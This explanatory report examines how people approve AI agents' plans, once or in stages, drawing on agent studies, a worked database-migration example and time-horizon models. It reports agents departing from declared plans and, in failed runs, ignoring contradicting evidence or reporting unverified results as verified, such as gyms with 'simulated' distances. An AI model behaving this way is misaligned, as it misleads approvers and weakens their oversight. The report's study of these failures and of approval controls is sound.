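In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for four sets of tasks and then carry them out one action at a time. They counted a plan as kept if the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, even if it did other things in between. Agents kept between 12 and 68 percent of their plans, depending on the model and the type of task.

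Longer plans did much worse, as the table shows for tasks on websites. The last column is an illustration that was not part of the study. It assumes an agent has an 80 percent chance of keeping each step, however long the plan is.

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | With an 80% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 73% | 62% | 70% | 51% or more |
| 4–5 | 39% | 32% | 25% | 33–41% |
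| 6–7 | 31% | 18% | 13% | 21–26% |
| 8–10 | 10% | 9% | 13% | 11–17% |
| More than 10 | 6% | 4% | 11% | 9% or less |

The illustration comes fairly close to the measured rates. Most of the decline could therefore occur even if agents were as likely to follow each step of a long plan as of a short one, because a longer plan has more steps where they can depart from it. Splitting a plan in two wouldn't help by itself. An agent with an 80 percent chance of following each step would keep to a five-step plan 33 percent of the time, but to two in a row only 11 percent of the time, the same as for one ten-step plan. A pause between the two halves helps only if somebody notices a departure and responds.

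Software can also force an agent to follow the kind of plan it has declared. When Oota and colleagues did this, success rose from 48 to 92 percent on simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software repairs. Keeping to the plan may not account for all of the improvement, because the planning method that worked best on the household tasks carries out several complete plans and picks the best result, which a user can't do when the agent is transferring real money.

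#### Whether the agent reports a problem

An approver can accept departures from a plan if the agent reports them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines about 94 long runs that failed. In 68 of them, before the failure became visible, the agent had received evidence that contradicted its mistaken belief or action. The agent acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

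Some part of the system flagged a departure in 29 of the runs. Thirty-four runs included a response, usually a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully corrected the problem. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief. An approver who looked only at the revised steps would probably miss this, so a revised plan needs to include what the agent now believes and the evidence for it. The study covers only failed runs and leaves out any in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered, so it can't show how often agents report problems in general.

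Anthropic's usage study is more favorable. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to let the user choose between approaches (35 percent of stops). A plan written at the start might have left those choices open or settled them too early. Anthropic can't tell whether the agent stopped at the right moments, and it didn't count changes of direction that the agent never mentioned.

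### Approving once or in stages

No published experiment seems to compare approving a whole plan once with approving it in stages. The study by He and colleagues comes closest. Among participants who could edit the plan, those who then let the agent run got the right result 47 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who also checked each action. But the second group approved individual actions rather than stages of a plan, and nobody could revise the plan after the agent had started. One participant would have preferred to go back to planning after seeing some results.

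The testers' approvals of dangerous commands don't show how well people would review a plan in stages either. The testers were answering dozens of small requests, while a person approving a plan in three stages would make three larger decisions with time to think between them. That person might stay much more attentive, or might relax after a first stage that went well.

A direct test would give two groups the same plan with a mistake in a late step. One group would approve the whole plan at the start, and the other would approve it in two or three blocks, seeing the results of each block before approving the next. The test would need some mistakes that are visible from the start and others that become visible only after the early results, since staged approval has an obvious advantage only with the second kind. It would also need sound plans, because the alarm task showed that people given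 another chance to improve a good plan may spoil it.

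## An argument by analogy: rolling-wave rules applied to AI task plans

Nobody has compared staged approval of an agent's plan with a single approval, so the case for staging rests largely on an analogy with projects. Designers of AI systems have proposed several parts of the practice, but they tend to write more about how to divide the work than about when a changed plan needs a new decision.

### What designers of AI systems have proposed

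Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposes what he calls the open agency model for large, consequential tasks. Some AI models propose plans, others criticize and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with time and budget limits, so no single agent has to both plan and act. Independent monitoring then guides revisions to the plan. The same powerful AI model could fill several of these roles. Drexler thinks the arrangement best suits jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, for which people also use rolling-wave planning. He doesn't specify how long a step should be or which revisions need a person's approval.

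Other proposals describe some of the mechanics. In *AgentX* (2025), a planner writes detailed steps for one stage at a time. It takes into account which stages are finished and which come later, so it doesn't plan work that belongs to another stage. The agent that does the work receives only the tools the stage requires. This method is close to rolling-wave planning, but its main purpose is to keep each plan small enough for the agent to complete. *Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (2026) divides the planning itself into steps. The system must finish each step and save its output before it begins the next, and people settle ambiguities at checkpoints.

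The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can call its planner again after the user has approved a plan, for example when a test fails or the scope changes. A defense contractor might be able to handle a failed test by replanning internally, but would have to involve the customer in a change of scope. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) come closer to a baseline by proposing to turn a person's loosely stated purpose into documents that people can inspect and the agent must follow.

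### An example: moving a customer database

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database of 2 million records to a new system over several days. The whole job would take a specialist about 24 hours of work. The operations manager, who will approve the plan, has $4,000 to spend. The agent's plan allocates $3,500, and the manager keeps the other $500 in reserve.

| Part of the plan | Scope | Limit | Permissions | End condition |
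|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: trial copy | Match the fields in the two systems and copy 20,000 records to a test database | $300, one day | Read the old system, write to the test database | All 20,000 records match, and any field without a match is on a list |
| Block 2: full copy | Copy all the records | $1,500, one day | Read the old system, write to the new one, which nobody uses yet | Record counts and account balances agree |
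| Block 3: rehearsal | Keep the two systems in step and practice switching | $1,000, one day | As in block 2, plus access to a practice website | Two successful switches, each followed by a successful return |
| Block 4: switch | Move staff and customers to the new system | $600, one day | Change live settings in an agreed two-hour period | No lost orders in the following 12 hours |
| Block 5: removal | Delete the old database 30 days later | $100, one hour | Delete that database only | A tested backup exists and the old database is gone |

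Only stage 1 has a task list. The agent will list the old system's fields, match each to a field in the new one, write a conversion program, copy the sample and compare the results. The other four stages resemble planning packages.

When the manager approves stage 1, the agent may spend up to $300 and use the two permissions in the first row. It can't write to the new system, even though the plan shows that it will need to do so the next day. The manager has seen the whole plan and considers $4,000 reasonable but, as in PRINCE2, authorizes only one stage at a time.

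#### What the agent may change alone

During the trial copy, the agent finds that the old system stores phone numbers in three formats, so it adds a conversion step and carries on. This only adds detail to the plan, since the phone numbers were always part of the records it had to move. The agent can also change the order in which it copies the tables, copy in smaller batches or rewrite its own program, as long as the stage's scope, limits, permissions and end condition stay the same.

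It also finds 40,000 duplicate customer records. Merging them might be useful, but nobody asked for it, and a bad merge could combine two people's orders. By the earlier test for added scope, this is new work, so the agent leaves the duplicates alone and reports them. The new system also has no field for whether a customer agreed to receive advertising. Dropping that information would change what the company gets at the end, so the agent has to ask.

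The last discovery is that 30 of the 20,000 sample records don't match. This doesn't meet the 100 percent end condition the manager approved, even though an agent could reasonably describe it as 99.85 percent success. The same error rate in the full copy would damage about 3,000 records. The agent can fix the errors or request a weaker condition, but it can't weaken the condition itself, because the approval would then provide very little control.

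#### What triggers a new approval

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for when an agent should pause and ask a person:

$$\text{Ask if } p_{\text{success}} < \tau, \text{ or the action is irreversible, or cost} > B.$$

Here $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable chance of success and $B$ is the amount the agent may spend on its own. Under the guide, the agent also asks when a task falls outside its defined scope. Software can check the cost, and can check for irreversible actions if somebody has listed them. The chance of success is harder to use, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may still be confident of success.

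The migration needs a few more triggers because the manager is approving a plan as well as individual actions. The agent must ask before it starts a new stage, gets a new permission or changes an end condition. It must also ask when its forecast for the whole job exceeds the $3,500 in the plan, even if the current stage is within its limit. Otherwise the manager could approve four affordable stages and then find there is no money left for the fifth.

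A spending limit can cause damage if it stops the agent at the wrong moment. An agent stopped at $600 halfway through the switch might leave some customers on each system. The software should therefore prevent the agent from starting a step it can't afford to finish or undo, rather than interrupt a step in progress.

#### What record to keep

Suppose stage 1 ends with 12 fields still on the list, and the agent proposes to handle them in block 2 for an extra $60. The manager could raise block 2 from $1,500 to $1,560 and reduce the reserve to $440. The record should contain both versions of the plan, the 12 fields, the reason for the change and the approver's name. If the agent overwrote the plan, block 2 would look as if it had always cost $1,560, and a bow wave of postponed fields could build up unnoticed.

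*Waypoint* (2026) similarly recommends a lasting plan for coding agents, with evidence of what the agent did, so that the user can compare the work with the original commitments. This comparison matters because some participants in its study relied on the plan instead of checking the code, assuming the agent had followed it.

The example borrows these project rules:

| Project rule | Version for an agent's plan | Main difference |
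|---|---|---|
| Work package | Detailed stage | Also lists permissions |
| Planning package | Coarse later block | Gives no authority to begin |
| Budget stays with its scope | No borrowing from later blocks | Software can block the transfer |
| Freeze period | Scope, limits, permissions and end condition stay fixed during a stage | Lasts for a stage instead of a set number of months |
| Internal replanning | The agent changes its methods and the order of tasks | May happen many times an hour |
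| Management reserve | The approver holds the spare money | The agent has to ask for it |
| Formal reprogramming | New approval when the forecast exceeds the total | The approver can also stop the job |

### How long the detailed stage should be

Defense contractors took their six-month window mostly from custom, but for agents there are at least some measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

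#### The constant-failure-rate model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves with every additional $H$ hours, where $H$ is the 50 percent horizon:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{t/H}.$$

The longest task with a 90 percent chance of success is

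$$t = H \times \frac{\ln 0.9}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.15H,$$

which is about 2.4 hours when $H$ is 16. A planner could use this to set the length of the detailed stage.

But dividing a job into stages doesn't by itself make success more likely. Under Ord's model, the 24-hour migration has a 35 percent chance of success in one piece. Ten stages of 2.4 hours have the same overall chance, because each has a 90 percent chance of success and all ten must succeed. The benefit has to come from what happens between the stages. If an approver spots every failed stage and the agent repeats it until it succeeds, the agent does about 27 hours' worth of work on average, compared with about 68 if it repeats the whole job until it succeeds. If the approver spots only half of the failures, the finished job is sound a little under 60 percent of the time.

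Repetition may also help less than this. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third and always failed on another third. If an agent fails a stage that is like the tasks GPT-5 always failed, it will probably fail again, so the approver would have to change the plan or give the work to a person.

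#### Evidence against a constant rate

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. The change followed an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found convincing because every model's failure rate fell as the task went on. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, $k$, to the formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{(t/H)^k}.$$

A $k$ of 1 gives the constant rate, but the estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. With a $k$ of 0.6, a 2.4-hour stage would succeed only about 80 percent of the time instead of 90.

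METR uses another curve, with a slope $\beta$ that it estimates separately for each model. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any chance of success $p$ as

$$t = H\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A slope of 1 roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80 percent horizon was a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, the 80 percent horizon was only about a tenth as long, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. With $H$ at 16 hours, the curves give very different stages:

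| Curve | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| Weibull, $k$ = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| METR's curve, slope 1 | 4 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 1.6 hours | 25 minutes | Under 1 minute |

METR found that the Weibull curve predicted held-out tasks about as well as most versions of its own curve, so the data don't show which to use.

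A falling failure rate could even make short stages harmful. If the rate falls because an agent becomes familiar with a job as it works, and each new stage makes it start again, a 24-hour job split into ten equal stages would succeed only 11 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent if done in one piece. Alternatively, the rate may only seem to fall because the tests mix easy and hard tasks, and the hard ones fail early, leaving mostly easy ones. In that case, dividing a particular job would not cause this harm. Until someone distinguishes between these explanations, it makes sense to let the same agent keep its notes and context from one stage to the next.

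#### Current horizons

METR calls measurements above 16 hours, the figure used in these examples, unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a stage with a 90 percent chance of success can be about 6 hours long under the constant rate, or about 1.7 hours under the Weibull curve.

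Individual time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even under the constant rate, the 90 percent stage would then fall anywhere between 50 minutes and 10 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds the doubling time robust but calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

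Agents also do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's research staff. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Estimated success also varied by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

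These figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate, under which a 46 percent success rate on three-hour tasks would imply only 21 percent on six-hour tasks. But they don't show what agents could do in a staged plan, because they count a task as a success only if it needed no intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

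Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do on real work. He compares an extrapolated 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours with a central estimate for OpenAI of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The two figures come from different tasks and definitions of success, so the exact ratio means little, but a manager with an untidy old database should plan for a horizon well below the benchmark one.

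#### Reliability and the cost of failure

Stage 1 of the migration would take a specialist about six hours. With a 16-hour horizon, the agent has a 77 percent chance of completing it at a constant rate, or 68 percent with the Weibull curve. Either chance is acceptable because a failed trial copy would lose at most $300 and a day. Cutting the stage into pieces of 2.4 hours would give the manager results that are harder to judge, such as half a list of matched fields.

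The switch in block 4 would take a specialist only two hours, but even the more favorable figure, a 92 percent chance of success, is too low for a step that could stop the company from taking orders. Raising it to 99 percent by shortening the stage would require stages of 14 minutes or less. Practice runs, a tested way to reverse the switch and a person watching it are more useful. A sensible stage therefore ends where somebody can check the result, much as GAO prefers planning windows that end at a milestone. The time horizon is only a rough warning that a stage may be too long.

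### Where agents differ from contractors

Detailed plans are expensive for a contractor, which is one of the main reasons to leave later work coarse. An agent could write task lists for all five parts of the migration in a minute and replace them after every result. In the earlier formula, the best interval between planning waves grows without limit as the cost of detail falls toward zero.

The manager still has limited time to read, so the agent can draft every stage while the manager reads only the next one closely. The detail in later stages may reveal a problem early, for example that nobody has the password for the live website. But that detail shouldn't give the agent any authority, and the manager should expect most of it to change.

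Because an agent replans quickly, it may change its tasks a hundred times in a stage, and a manager who had to approve each change would soon stop reading them. In the migration, the freeze therefore covers only the terms the manager approved, not the individual tasks.

A contractor also has legal duties and can lose payments if it breaks the earned-value rules. The agent has no contract or fee to lose, and the company that runs it has to deal with angry customers. Rules that work through penalties therefore need a technical replacement. The replacement is sometimes stronger, since an agent without the password for the old database can't delete it, whereas an auditor usually finds a contractor's improper budget transfer afterwards. But an agent with permission to write to the new system can still fill it with wrong addresses.

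The contract protects the contractor too, because the contractor's requests for extra payment leave a record of added scope. An agent will usually do the extra work without making such a request. If the manager asks for merged duplicates, then a new report, then a connection to the billing system, the only warning that the scope has grown may be the running total of cost and time.

#### Waiting for the approver

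Contractors work for months between major approvals, so a week's wait matters little. Suppose an agent works six times as fast as a specialist. It then finishes each 2.4-hour stage in 24 minutes and all ten in four hours. If the manager needs an hour to answer each request, the approvals take ten hours. The 42-minute stages from the Weibull curve would require about 35 approvals.

People may also answer less carefully when they get more requests, as in the earlier experiment with dangerous commands. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Software blocks the clearly dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For the migration, the software could prevent any deletion in the old system until block 5 and allow all reads and test copies. The manager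 would then see only a few requests, provided somebody has sorted the actions correctly.

#### Early steps that commit later ones

Stage-by-stage approval works best when the approver can still say no at the next stage. Some early steps remove that choice. Suppose the agent gives every customer a new account number during the full copy, and the delivery company starts printing those numbers on its labels. Going back would then involve changing another company's records, even though nobody has approved the switch. An email telling customers the date of the move has a similar effect and can't be recalled.

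Spending limits don't catch this, since assigning a number costs almost nothing. The manager therefore needs to know, before approving a stage, which decisions the stage would make hard to undo, and the agent should then plan the affected later work in more detail. Project planners do the same with parts that take a long time to arrive, such as the forging in the earlier example. However, an agent can list only the commitments it recognizes, and it may not know about the delivery company.

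### The case for approving the whole plan at once

These hidden commitments are one reason to prefer a single approval of a complete plan. *Osprey* (2025) takes this approach for particle accelerators, where a wrong setting can be costly. The system writes the full plan before it uses any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Its designers argue that agents that decide one action at a time let early errors spread and give people few natural points to step in. An operator who sees all the steps together can also notice if, say, step 2 makes step 9 impossible.

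A single approval also keeps the manager from gradually losing the freedom to say no. When approval comes in stages, the company has spent most of the money and perhaps told its customers by the time the manager has to decide on the switch. The manager may then approve a doubtful plan because stopping would be embarrassing, even though they might have rejected the same plan at the start.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for automated chemistry laboratories that runs multiple experiments under one approval. A person first approves the samples it may use, the objective, the number of injections and the method. The agent then runs experiments without further sign-off, while software checks every submission against the approved terms. It can choose its next experiment based on the last result, so the plan can change within those terms.

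But a manager can see a whole plan without authorizing all of it. The manager in the example sees all five parts on the first day and can object to the switch before the agent copies anything. The manager can't yet see that the advertising field is missing, because only the trial copy reveals it. A careful review of a complete plan would have missed this too, unless somebody happened to know the new system well. Many good plans in the earlier user study also failed because of errors that arose later.

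The laboratory's approach works because its experiments resemble each other and software can check each one against a short list of limits. The full copy is similar, since it repeats the same comparison 2 million times. The switch is different because the decision to go ahead depends on how the rehearsals went and whether the company can risk an interruption that week.

So once the trial copy has succeeded, the manager could reasonably approve the full copy and the rehearsal together, as long as the agent writes only to systems nobody is using and keeps the new account numbers inside the company. The manager would then make four decisions instead of five: to start the trial, to copy and rehearse, to switch, and to delete the old database.
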